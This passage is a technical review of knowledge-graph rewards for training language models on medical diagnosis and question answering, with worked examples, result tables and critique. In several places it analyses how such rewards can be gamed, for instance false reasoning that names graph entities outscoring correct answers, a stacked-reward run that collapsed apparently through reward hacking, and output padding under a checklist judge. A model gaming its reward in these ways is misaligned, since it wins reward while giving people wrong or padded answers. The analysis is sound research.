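Suppose the graph contains four facts: pneumonia causes fever and cough, and rhinitis causes cough and a runny nose. If a patient reports fever and cough, both diseases are candidates. The subgraph also includes the runny nose, which the patient didn't mention, because rhinitis causes it.

The table gives the scores with c at 0.7 and all links equally strong. For the similarity score, each entity starts with a distinct feature, and the example leaves out the learned weights. Yan and colleagues don't specify how scores from several symptoms combine, so the example averages them. It also assumes a temperature of 0.1.

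| Score | Candidate | From fever | From cough | Average | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Pneumonia | 0.345 | 0.206 | 0.275 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Rhinitis | 0.067 | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.20 |
| Similarity | Pneumonia | 0.957 | 0.813 | 0.885 | 0.98 |
| Similarity | Rhinitis | 0.214 | 0.813 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Fever separates pneumonia from rhinitis, because a walker starting at fever has to pass through pneumonia and cough to reach rhinitis. Cough is one link away from both diseases, so it doesn't help separate them. With µ at 0.2, the reward is 0.84 for answering "pneumonia" and 0.16 for answering "rhinitis".

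The links don't record how often a disease causes a symptom. The prompts also list symptoms that the patient denies, but the formulas have no term for them.

### Results on four datasets

Yan and colleagues tested the method on four Chinese datasets. MZ, DXY and GMD are public collections of conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers built the fourth, MED-D, from unpublished hospital records, so that the models could not have seen it in pretraining. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from InternLM. For comparison, they trained the same models with RLAIF, using preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and with SFT on the doctors' diagnoses.

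The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models. The last row uses no language model and shows how often the disease with the highest graph score was correct.

| | GMD | DXY | MZ | MED-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diseases | 12 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Patients | 2,390 | 526 | 710 | 3,992 |
| Untrained models | 37.8% | 29.8% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| RLAIF | 47.5% | 39.5% | 41.8% | 22.5% |
| RLKGF | 53.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 24.6% |
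| SFT, all weights | 67.0% | 52.9% | 42.1% | 39.9% |
| Graph alone | 79.1% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

The average gains over RLAIF are 5.67 points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY and 8.38 on MZ. For MED-D, Yan and colleagues report a gain of 1.21 points, but the gains in their detailed results average 2.12.

Much of the average gain on DXY and MZ comes from a single model in each case. On DXY, RLAIF reduced the accuracy of Qwen1.5-4B from 40.0% to 31.4%, while RLKGF raised it to 68.9%. Without this model, the average gain on DXY is 6.3 points. On MZ, the smallest model accounts for half of the average gain. It scored 0.4% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four diseases, so it was mostly failing to name a disease from the list. RLAIF left it at 2.8%, and RLKGF raised it to 32.4%. Much of that improvement must come from the model learning to follow the instructions.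 Yan and colleagues don't count wrong diagnoses and "UNKNOWN" answers separately, so we can't tell how much of any gain came from answering more often.

The choice of AI judge also affects the comparison. Yan and colleagues repeated RLAIF for five of the models with two larger judges, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. With the best of the three judges for each model and dataset, RLKGF's average lead is 3.6 points on GMD, 5.2 on DXY and 5.1 on MZ. Choosing the judge after seeing the test results favours RLAIF, yet RLKGF still wins 14 of the 15 comparisons. Its advantage over AI preferences on this task seems real, but smaller than the headline figures.

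The two parts of the reward contribute about equally. Removing the walk score lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.3 points on the three public datasets, and removing the similarity score lowered it by 1.5 to 2.7.

### Why the graph beats the models it trains

The graph alone outperformed every model trained with it. The best of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 71% on GMD (the graph scored 79%), 73% on DXY (83%), 63% on MZ (68%) and 38% on MED-D (81%). A hospital with this graph and a list of symptoms would get better diagnoses by looking up the disease with the highest score than by using one of the models.

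The gap is largest on MED-D, which has 20 diseases and about 18 symptoms per patient. Yan and colleagues observe that disease scores move closer together as the number of candidates grows. Even when the correct disease scores highest, the policy receives almost as much reward for naming another, so training does little to correct it.

The graph's own accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the graph seems to come from the same patients as the test. In an experiment with an incomplete graph, Yan and colleagues treated the disease-symptom links in DXY as the full set. Their coverage percentages exactly fit the symptom counts that *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives for all of DXY, including its test cases. If the main experiments used these links, every test patient's symptoms were already connected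 to the correct disease. The graph in an example from GMD also looks more like a record of what individual patients reported than like textbook medicine, since it links enteritis, dermatitis and coronary heart disease to throat discomfort.

Simpler methods also do well on these datasets. *NeuralSympCheck* (2022), a paper on a symptom-checking system, reports that a baseline classifier given all of a patient's symptoms reached 77.3% on DXY and 65.8% on MZ, slightly above the best RLKGF-trained model. DXY has only about 100 test cases, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance.

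Yan and colleagues conclude that SFT remains the most effective way to put knowledge into a model, especially with large datasets. SFT beat RLKGF for all seven models on GMD and MED-D. On the smaller datasets, RLKGF beat SFT for four models on DXY and five on MZ. SFT needs a correct diagnosis for every training patient, while the RLKGF reward doesn't use one directly.

Another option is to put the relevant part of the graph in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-3B, this method scored 70.5% on GMD without further training, almost the same as RLKGF's 71.1%. It did worse than RLKGF on DXY but better on MZ and MED-D. Adding the graph to the prompt of an RLKGF-trained model raised accuracy on GMD for all seven models, so training had not taught them everything useful in the graph.

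### Transfer to another dataset

RLKGF has a clearer advantage over SFT when the test patients come from another dataset. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on GMD and tested it on DXY. The model's accuracy was 0.61 after RLKGF and 0.37 after SFT, compared with 0.45 before either.

SFT on the doctors' diagnoses may have taught the model habits specific to GMD, such as favouring its common diseases. Under RLKGF, the model learns from its own diagnoses. In the FLAME experiments on biographies, training a model on its own answers had a similar benefit. But this transfer test covers one model and one pair of datasets, and some diseases, such as pneumonia, appear in both. It doesn't show that the model would handle diseases missing from its training graph.

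### When facts are missing from the graph

Removing one fact from the small example can reverse the reward. Without the link between pneumonia and fever, fever no longer leads to any disease, and only cough counts. The walk score after the softmax is 0.64 for rhinitis and 0.36 for pneumonia. Rhinitis scores higher because it is also linked to runny nose, which the patient doesn't have, and a walk that goes from rhinitis to runny nose has to come back through rhinitis. The similarity score still favours pneumonia, but it has little weight. The final reward is 0.55 for rhinitis and 0.45 for pneumonia, so training now favours the wrong diagnosis.

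*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a related problem with lists of acceptable answers written by language models. A reward based on such a list gives no credit for correct answers it omits and gives credit for any wrong answers it includes. In RLKGF, a missing link can cause both errors at once, because the candidates' scores add up to 1 and any score pneumonia loses goes to rhinitis.

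Yan and colleagues tested an incomplete graph by replacing the DXY links with those in a separately built Chinese medical graph, which contained 69 of the 131 links. Overall accuracy with this graph was 52%, compared with 83% for the complete graph alone and 73% for the best model trained with the complete graph.

| Disease | Links present | Diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 18 of 23 (78%) | 74% |
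| Allergic rhinitis | 15 of 24 (63%) | 89% |
| Pneumonia | 16 of 29 (55%) | 29% |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 9 of 22 (41%) | 55% |
| Childhood diarrhoea | 11 of 33 (33%) | 25% |

The system tended to diagnose a disease more accurately when the graph contained more of its links, but the relationship is weak, and each row covers only about 20 patients. Pneumonia had more of its links in the graph than hand, foot and mouth disease, yet the system diagnosed it correctly about half as often. This may be because pneumonia shares symptoms such as fever and cough with upper respiratory infections, which the graph covers better. The number of missing facts may matter less than whether they distinguish the disease from similar ones.

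A graph can also guide training without deciding which answer is best. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, tested this in small grid games where a program must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The program always received the real reward for reaching the goal, and Syed added a bonus for progress that matched the graph, using a formula that in theory leaves the best strategy unchanged. On a measure of learning speed, programs scored 0.39 without a graph, 0.66 with three correct facts and 0.42 with three wrong ones, so the wrong facts did no measurable harm. When Syed instead used the graph to forbid actions, programs scored 0.75 with three correct facts, but three wrong facts made the game impossible to solve.

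These games are far simpler than language, but they point to a weakness in RLKGF. Its graph score is the whole reward, so there is no separate reward for the correct diagnosis to outweigh a mistake in the graph. Later medical systems include a separate reward for the correct answer. *MedCEG* (2025) gives a weight of 0.6 to the final answer and 0.3 to reasoning checked against a graph, and *Lung-R1* (2026) rewards both agreement with a reference diagnosis and support from a graph.

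### Can the graph replace human feedback?

Yan and colleagues call RLKGF a competitive alternative to RLHF, but they did not train any model on human preferences. They compared RLKGF with RLAIF, SFT and prompts containing the graph. They cite a rule of thumb that RLHF and RLAIF reach about 70% of SFT's performance, and say that RLKGF consistently meets this standard. But one InternLM model reached 20% on MED-D after RLKGF, less than half of the 47% it reached after SFT. Even if RLKGF always passed 70%, that would not show how human feedback performs on these diagnoses.

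The experiments also don't compare RLKGF with a simpler reward based only on whether the model's diagnosis is correct. The researchers could have run this comparison, because each dataset already contains the doctor's diagnosis. Without it, we don't know whether training on the graph's graded scores works better. RLKGF would be most useful where a good graph exists but nobody has diagnosed the training patients, which the experiments don't test.

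The data behind the graphs also required human work. According to Xu and colleagues, four annotators with medical backgrounds labelled the symptoms in DXY. Four doctors checked MED-D. RLKGF therefore doesn't need people to compare answers, but it still relies on some expert labelling.

A choice from a closed list is also much easier to score than the answers people usually judge in RLHF, because software only has to find the disease named in the answer and look up its score. A reply to a real patient might explain the diagnosis, recommend a drug and say how urgently to see a doctor, but the RLKGF reward covers none of this. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward largely ignores fluency and that they tested only diagnosis.

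Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, come closer to a direct comparison with human preferences. They trained versions of Mistral-7B to give clinical recommendations in free text, using ORPO, a method similar to DPO. One version was trained on 5,000 human preferences and another on pairs ranked by a graph network. The network's score falls if an answer would push the body outside safe ranges, makes implausible connections or combines drugs that interact dangerously.

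Physicians judged 100 answers from each model, independently of the graph and without knowing which model wrote each answer. They found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the graph-trained model's answers and 14.1% of the preference-trained model's. With so few answers, the true rate for the graph-trained model could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

But the two versions differed in more than their judge. The graph-trained model went through five rounds, each with new pairs made from its latest answers. On the main safety score, which the graph network computes, it scored 21.3 points higher than the preference-trained model, and removing the repeated rounds lowered its score by 11.5 points. Its training questions also seem to come from the same set of artificial scenarios as the test. Abdullah and colleagues did not run RLHF with PPO, so they did not test the full procedure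 that RLKGF aims to replace.

Gaps in this graph can have the opposite effect from those in RLKGF. If the graph lacks a dangerous drug interaction, an unsafe recommendation goes unpenalised and can earn a high reward. Poor graph coverage was the largest source of the remaining failures, and two-thirds of those cases were in cancer care, where treatments change quickly.

The closest follow-up to RLKGF combines the graph reward with SFT. Thoi, Tran and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune small models on diagnoses, including plausible wrong ones that help the model tell similar diseases apart. They then apply a reward designed for graphs that link symptoms to diseases. They report that this hybrid outperforms pure reinforcement learning on datasets including DXY, GMD and MED-D, and transfers better between datasets. The result fits the strong performance of SFT in Yan's experiments and suggests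 that a graph reward works better alongside correct examples than in place of them. The study doesn't test whether either could replace human preferences.

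## Rewarding reasoning that follows a path in the graph

RLKGF scored only the disease that a model named, so the reasoning behind the diagnosis had no effect on the reward. Kansal and Jha reward a model for choosing the right answer and for mentioning what is on the graph path that supports it. Other systems match whole triples, check claims against the graph or compare entire graphs. In experiments that separate the two parts of the reward, adding the reasoning check to a reward for right answers usually improves results by only a few points.

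### From a path to a question

Kansal and Jha use a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical concepts and the relations between them. A language model turns each path into a multiple-choice question with four options. Each question comes with its path and an example of step-by-step reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This process produced 24,660 training questions with paths of one to three hops. Kansal and Jha used 19,660 of them for SFT and the remaining 5,000 for GRPO. They trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and tested them on 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops.

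One five-hop test question describes a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who can't eat enough during chemotherapy. Her doctor is considering a treatment to help her build muscle, and the model must choose the most important concern. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need contraception. The path behind the question includes pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone, but also brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug. The trained 14B model chose the correct answer without mentioning the last two, which are irrelevant to this patient. So a path can consist of true facts without being the reasoning a doctor would use.

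### What the reward counts

The reward compares the words in the model's reasoning with the words for the entities on the path:

coverage = path words found in the reasoning / all path words

path reward = 1.2 × coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two entities match, up to a maximum of 1.5

total reward = path reward + 0.1 if the answer is right, or path reward − 1 if it is wrong

A penalty for repetitive text can then reduce the path reward. The cap of 1.5 never changes the result, because full coverage earns exactly 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

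Suppose a graph contains the path fever → pneumonia → amoxicillin → rash, with the links "symptom of", "treated with" and "can cause". The question describes a patient with a fever who is treated for pneumonia and develops a rash, and asks which drug is the likely cause. The table shows the total reward before any repetition penalty.

| Path entities named | Path reward | Total if right | Total if wrong |
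|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Two | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Three | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| All four | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A model might write, "The fever rules out pneumonia, and amoxicillin never causes a rash, so the answer is ibuprofen." Both medical claims and the answer are wrong, but the response mentions all four entities and earns 0.5. If the model instead writes, "This looks like a reaction to the antibiotic", and chooses the correct option, the response mentions none of the entities and earns 0.1.

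GRPO makes this reversal more serious because Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers to each question. With two answers, the higher-scoring one always gets the same positive advantage and the lower-scoring one the same negative advantage, however close their rewards are. If these two answers were sampled together, training would make the false one more likely.

In the example, the question contains three of the four entities, so a model earns 1.2 of the path reward just by restating it. This matters less if both sampled answers restate the question, because GRPO rewards only the difference between them.

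The paper describes the check in two incompatible ways. The main text gives the word-matching formula above, while an algorithm in the appendix extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them against the path. Verifying triples would catch the claim that amoxicillin never causes a rash, but it would require software, or a model trained to judge paths, that can tell which relation a sentence asserts. Kansal and Jha give no formula for such a check, so their stated constants fit the word-matching version.

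### Results on longer paths

After SFT on all 24,660 questions, the 14B model answered 75.95% of the test questions correctly. With SFT on 19,660 questions and GRPO on the other 5,000, it reached 83.62%. The test gives no option to decline, so the additional correct answers replaced wrong ones, which fell by about a third.

The gain over SFT was 7.5 percentage points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although training included no path longer than three hops. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward teaches the model to combine facts. However, the model's accuracy was highest on the five-hop questions, at 89.33%, so a longer path evidently doesn't make a question harder for it. Its accuracy varied much more with difficulty rating, from 93.49% on the easiest questions to 56.75% on the hardest, where SFT scored 48.93%.

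The SFT and GRPO runs also differ in more than the reward. Kansal and Jha used LoRA for SFT, which trains only a small set of added weights, but updated the whole model during GRPO. When they limited GRPO to the added weights, the 8B model scored 66.75%, below the 70.86% it reached with SFT alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from updating the whole model.

### How much the graph adds

Kansal and Jha tested different rewards on the 8B model after SFT. The ordinary answer reward in the table gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the penalised version gives 0.1 and −1.

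| Reward used in GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Ordinary answer reward only | 79.46% |
| Penalised answer reward only | 79.54% |
| Path and ordinary answer reward | 68.03% |
| Path and penalised answer reward | 82.20% |
| All rewards | 55.21% |

The best combination improved on SFT by 11.3 points. The penalised answer reward alone accounted for 8.7 of those points, and adding the path contributed the other 2.7. Training on the path alone worked about as well as training on answers alone, even though the policy received no direct signal about whether its answer was right. The path contains information about the answer, though, because software built the question from the path.

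The large difference between the two combined rewards, 68.03% and 82.20%, is hard to explain. Kansal and Jha say that penalising wrong answers encourages the model to try other lines of reasoning. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any amount added to every answer. Changing the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0.1 and −1 therefore does little except widen the gap between them from 1.0 to 1.1. In the amoxicillin example, both versions rank every pair of answers in the same order, so with two samples they would train the model identically.

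The results without the path reward fit this analysis, because the two answer rewards produced scores within 0.1 points of each other. Something else must explain the 14-point difference with the path reward. The training may be unstable, or the code may differ from the formulas. A copying error is also possible, since 68.03% appears elsewhere in the paper as the result of a different run.

Kansal and Jha report one accuracy for each setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. A gain of 2.7 points on 3,675 questions is larger than chance in the choice of test questions would normally produce. But if accuracy can differ by 14 points between two nearly identical rewards, a single run is weak evidence that rewarding the path caused the 2.7-point gain.

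Their experiments without SFT give further reason for doubt. Starting from the original 8B model, which scored 64.98%, they ran GRPO on 5,000, 10,000 and all 24,660 questions. Each time, accuracy was 1.8 to 3.3 points higher with the ordinary answer reward alone than with the path reward added. Across the paper, adding the path to an answer reward lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons.

### Why adding more rewards can fail

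The run with all rewards scored 55.21%, which is lower than the model's accuracy before any training. It combined the path and the ordinary answer reward with two others. One measured how many words the reasoning shared with Gemini's example:

similarity = words in both texts / words in either text

The other score was meant to measure the quality of the reasoning, but a model could get full marks without making a true statement. Half of the score came from writing more than 20 characters, 30% from using words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% from using numbered lists.

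If the four rewards were added together, a right answer would contribute 1 point out of a possible 4.5. The policy could then gain more by imitating the style of a good explanation than by choosing the right option. Kansal and Jha suggest that reward hacking or conflicts between the rewards caused the collapse, but they don't report which of the added rewards was responsible. The model without SFT did not collapse with the same mixture and scored 68.44%.

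### What the medical test measures

The training questions, reward and test questions all use the same graph, and the training and test sets are less separate than the main text suggests. Kansal and Jha explain in an appendix that they deliberately allowed single entities and triples to appear in both. Most test questions share at least one triple with a training question.

Memorising whole chains doesn't seem to explain the results. Only 1% of the test questions share a chain of three triples with the training data, and the model answered 78.4% of those correctly, compared with 82.0% of questions that share no triple. The training and test questions were made in similar ways, which could still help the model. Kansal and Jha report that their 14B model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longer paths, but those general models weren't trained on questions made this way. QwQ-Med-3, a 32B model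 trained by SFT on similar data, is a fairer comparison. When each model answered 16 times and the most common answer counted, the 14B model led by 9.4 points on the hardest questions and trailed by 2.5 on the easiest.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also a poor measure of false statements in the reasoning. In the question about Ewing's sarcoma, the model wrote that the 17-year-old was not yet of childbearing age. This is false, but it affects neither the reward nor the test score. Kansal and Jha did not measure how often such statements appeared before and after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model hallucinates less.

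### Matching whole triples

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, use a stricter match. (They are a different team from the one that developed RLKGF.) A triple counts only if its head entity, relation and tail entity all appear in the model's reasoning:

path reward = triples with all three parts present / triples on the correct path

total reward = answer score + α × path reward

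The answer score is an F1 score, because many of the questions have several correct answers. It falls when the model leaves out correct answers or adds wrong ones. The setting α controls the weight of the path.

The model receives the relevant part of the graph in its prompt, so it has to find facts there rather than recall them. Most of the questions don't come with a correct path, so software finds every path from the entities in the question to the known answers, up to a maximum length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then removes the paths that don't fit the question. This filtering addresses the kind of irrelevant path found in the Ewing's sarcoma example, but it makes the reward depend on another model's judgement.

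Requiring the relation makes it harder to earn the reward by listing names, but the three parts of the triple don't have to form a true statement. With the triple (Marie Curie, physics prize year, 1903), the false sentence "Marie Curie's physics prize year was 1911, not 1903" would count as a match.

Training starts with SFT on reasoning written by Gemini, then uses GRPO with the answer score alone, and finally GRPO with both rewards. Yan and colleagues tested the method on Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and WebQSP, two question sets based on Freebase, a general knowledge graph. Adding the path reward to the answer score raised F1 from 70.8 to 73.9 on CWQ and from 77.3 to 81.3 on WebQSP. The CWQ figures seem to come from a Qwen model and the WebQSP figures from a Llama model, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

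The path reward also made the reasoning on CWQ about a quarter shorter, while the share of correct-path triples that the model found rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The reward seems to have helped the model search more directly, although rewarding it for mentioning triples could have encouraged padding. These results show that the model uses a supplied graph better, but they don't test what it states from memory.

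### Checking every claim against the graph

Coverage measures how much of the correct path a model mentions, so a false claim about something else costs nothing. *Lung-R1* instead checks what share of the model's own claims the graph supports. Its graph of lung medicine contains 59,038 entities and 164,308 links. The reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

diagnosis = rating from 0 to 5 / 5

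claims = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

steps = valid path steps / all path steps

total reward = 0.50 × diagnosis + 0.25 × claims + 0.25 × steps

A step is valid if it uses the right type of relation in the right direction. Suppose an answer gets 4 out of 5 for its diagnosis, the graph fully supports four of its six medical claims and partly supports one more, and three of its four path steps are valid. The reward is then 0.40 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.78.

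This design penalises the false claim that amoxicillin never causes a rash, which the word count would reward. It also encourages a model to leave out true claims, as does any graph lookup that counts facts missing from the graph as errors. One supported claim scores the same on this part as ten. Coverage has the opposite weakness because it encourages a model to mention more.

A response with a wrong diagnosis that scores 0 still receives a total reward of 0.50 if the graph supports every claim and step, the same total as a response with a perfect diagnosis but no supported claims or steps.

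The experiments provide little evidence that this reward improves diagnosis. The table shows the 14B model before and after reinforcement learning. Five language models scored the written answers and the diagnoses from 0 to 5.

| Test | After SFT | After SFT and graph-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| 250 multiple-choice questions | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 250 written questions | 4.298 | 4.416 |
| 300 diagnoses from patient records | 4.3575 | 4.3583 |

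The gain on the multiple-choice test was one extra correct answer, and the diagnosis score hardly changed. Written answers improved slightly, but the researchers did not train a version on the diagnosis rating alone, so even that improvement can't be credited to the graph. SFT had a much larger effect in the 7B experiments, raising the model's diagnosis score from 3.70 to 4.35.

### Comparing entire graphs

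Another option is to turn the model's answer into a small graph and compare it with a reference graph. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, used this method to train models on Chinese history. Software extracts people, places, dates and relations from the answer. An embedding function then represents each graph as a list of numbers, and the factual reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

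factual reward = cosine(numbers for answer graph, numbers for reference graph)

The full reward is a weighted sum of this score and scores for logical coherence, format and repetition. Yang and colleagues don't give the weights or identify the embedding function.

A single similarity score doesn't show which fact is wrong. If an answer about Marie Curie gives the wrong prize year but is otherwise correct, its graph still shares nearly all its links with the reference, so the error lowers the score only slightly unless the embedding is very sensitive to dates. Yang and colleagues say that reversed relations and mistakes in time order receive a negative reward, but their formula has no separate term for them.

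Reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of Chinese history from 59.37% to 71.21% for the 0.5B model and from 87.56% to 90.37% for the 7B model. This test doesn't come from the reference graphs, so it is more informative about general accuracy. But Yang and colleagues report no comparison without the factual reward, so format training or the coherence score might explain the gains.

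They also had three language models rate historical accuracy on 300 questions. All three rated the 7B model 7.5 to 12.1 points higher after reinforcement learning. But the final model scored 58.45 out of 100 with GPT-4o, 56.36 with Qwen-Max and 80.45 with Gemini 2.5, a spread too wide for the ratings to serve as an estimate of the share of true statements.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

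The rewards in *Lung-R1* and in Kansal and Jha's experiments can favour a wrong answer with well-matched reasoning. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving credit for reasoning only if the final answer is correct.

A language model first extracts a graph from texts about agriculture, law or medicine. Software then selects two connected triples and hides one of their three entities, and a language model writes a fill-in-the-blank question from them. For example, the path (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie), (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) might become "Marie Curie married ____, who was born in Paris." The hidden entity is the correct answer, so a simple program can mark responses even though the question isn't multiple choice.

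The graph doesn't check the reasoning. Instead, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question, and a smaller model judges which ones the reasoning meets. The reward is:

total reward = format score + 6 + share of criteria met, if the answer is right

total reward = format score, if the answer is wrong

The format score is at most 0.75, so a wrong answer can never score more than that, while a right answer that meets 80% of the criteria can score 7.55. Applying the same rule to Kansal and Jha's formula would lower the score of the false answer about amoxicillin from 0.5 to −1.

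Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the reward for a 3B Qwen model and tested it on questions that did not come from their graphs.

| Reward | Agriculture (SeedBench) | Law (LawBench) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning credit even for wrong answers | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| No credit for the right answer | 43.5% | 36.9% | 66.9% |

Without a reward for correct answers, the model learned to write longer texts, which met more criteria. Its output grew until the computers ran out of memory after about 500 steps.

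The drop when wrong answers could earn reasoning credit is more surprising, because a right answer was still worth at least 5 points more than a wrong one with the same format. A likely explanation is that GRPO-style training rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, and half of them meet 50% of the criteria while the other half meet 60%. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as when half the answers are wrong and half are right. On hard questions, training would therefore push the model strongly towards reasoning that the judge scores highly, even though every answer is false. Giving no credit to wrong answers removes this push.

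The next table compares training on an answer reward alone with training that also scores the reasoning, in the three papers that tested both. The figures for CWQ and WebQSP show how often the prediction contained a correct answer.

| Source | Test | Answer reward alone | With reasoning reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha, 8B | Questions from the UMLS graph | 79.5% | 82.2% | 2.7 |
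| Yan and colleagues | CWQ | 81.5% | 82.6% | 1.1 |
| Yan and colleagues | WebQSP | 90.2% | 92.8% | 2.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3B | SeedBench | 61.6% | 62.8% | 1.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3B | LawBench | 38.0% | 43.3% | 5.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3B | MedQA | 75.9% | 78.5% | 2.6 |

The gains are all positive but small, and the first row uses the most favourable of Kansal and Jha's combinations. The last three rows measure the effect of a checklist rather than agreement with a graph. In that system, the graph supplies the questions and their answer keys.

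How questions are made from the graph may matter as much as the reasoning reward. Yuan and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model on multiple-choice questions made with a method called BDS, which Kansal and Jha also used. Across several tests in each field, this model averaged 72.1% in agriculture, 62.9% in law and 75.0% in medicine, compared with 78.1%, 68.5% and 83.0% for the model trained with the fill-in-the-blank method and its reward. In law and medicine, the BDS model did worse than the standard Qwen model, which had no training on these texts. Its training did not include Kansal and Jha's path reward, so the result doesn't test their full method, but it does show that training on questions from a graph can fail to improve accuracy on questions from elsewhere.

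## Training a model to judge graph paths

To reward a model for following a path, developers must know which path is correct. Kansal and Jha know the correct path because they made each question from one. A doctor's notes on a real patient don't specify a path, and a graph usually contains many possible ones. For example, a medical graph may link a cough to pneumonia, asthma, heart failure and the side effects of a blood-pressure drug. All of these links are true, but perhaps only one explains this patient's cough. A lookup can confirm that a link exists but not that it is relevant, so several teams have trained models to judge paths.

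A correct answer doesn't show that the path to it is correct. In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the paths "nationality" and "sibling → nationality" both reach the correct answer, but only the second matches the question. They also sampled 200 training questions from CWQ, the question set based on Freebase, each with several paths to a correct answer. Ranking the paths by how well their endpoints matched the known answers put the reference path first for only 22.2% of the questions, while a small judge they had trained put it first for 71.8%.

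### Learning from hospital notes

Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, trained judges on notes about intensive-care patients. They reasoned that checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one. Software picked out the medical concepts in each note and followed links up to two hops from them in a graph based on UMLS. Paths that ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses counted as positive, and all others as negative. The 326 notes produced 27,535 training examples.

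These labels depend only on where a path ends, so a path that reaches the right diagnosis through an irrelevant link is still labeled positive. This is the weakness that Gao and colleagues describe.

Khatwani and colleagues turned the paths into five tasks. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-1 score on each task before training, after SFT on that task, and after SFT on choosing one path from ten. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

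| Task | Untrained | SFT on this task | SFT on choosing from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the one valid path from ten | 19.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Choose the valid path from two | 78.8 | 74.8 | 34.0 |
| Find all valid paths among ten | 28.2 | 18.3 | 43.1 |
| Predict the next hop | 1.2 | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| Complete a partial path | 4.3 | 18.5 | 6.6 |

After learning to choose from ten paths, the model became much worse at choosing from two, which should be easier. It seems to have learned the format of the task from SFT more than how to judge a path.

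The researchers then compared methods of training a model to choose one of ten options. In GRPO, a correct choice earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Some methods also used explanations of the correct choice, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for 2,577 examples. In "distilling step by step", the model learns to write the explanation and make the choice as two separate tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
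|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 4.8 | 27.0 |
| SFT | 52.9 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 15.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 85.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| SFT on explanations, then GRPO | 46.3 | 5.7 | 20.6 |
| Distilling step by step | 59.5 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| Distilling step by step, then GRPO | 59.7 | 77.2 | 84.4 |

SFT followed by GRPO raised Qwen2.5's score from 19.3 to 85.0, but GRPO hardly changed the other two models after SFT. Those models may have made too few correct choices for GRPO to learn from, but that can't fully explain the results, because GRPO also added almost nothing to Qwen2.5 after distillation. The scores aren't percentages of correct choices, because a wrong path can share words with the right one.

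### Better judging without better diagnosis

Khatwani and colleagues next asked the trained models to write diagnoses for new patients. They scored these diagnoses with ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with the reference in the same order. The Qwen2.5 judge that had reached 85.0 scored 12.98, compared with 21.10 for the untrained model and 22.71 after SFT on diagnoses.

Among three trained versions of Qwen3, diagnosis scores fell as judging scores rose. The versions that scored 53.2, 73.7 and 77.2 on judging scored 19.5, 17.2 and 15.9 on diagnosis. All three beat the untrained model's 5.7, but SFT on diagnoses reached 22.2. The Gemma version that judged best scored 22.2 on diagnosis, about the same as untrained Gemma's 22.5.

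The results are more mixed on 251 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. For each model, the last row uses the path-trained version that had written the best diagnoses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.2% | 31.1% |
| SFT on MedQA | 63.3% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Path training | 64.9% | 57.0% | 43.4% |

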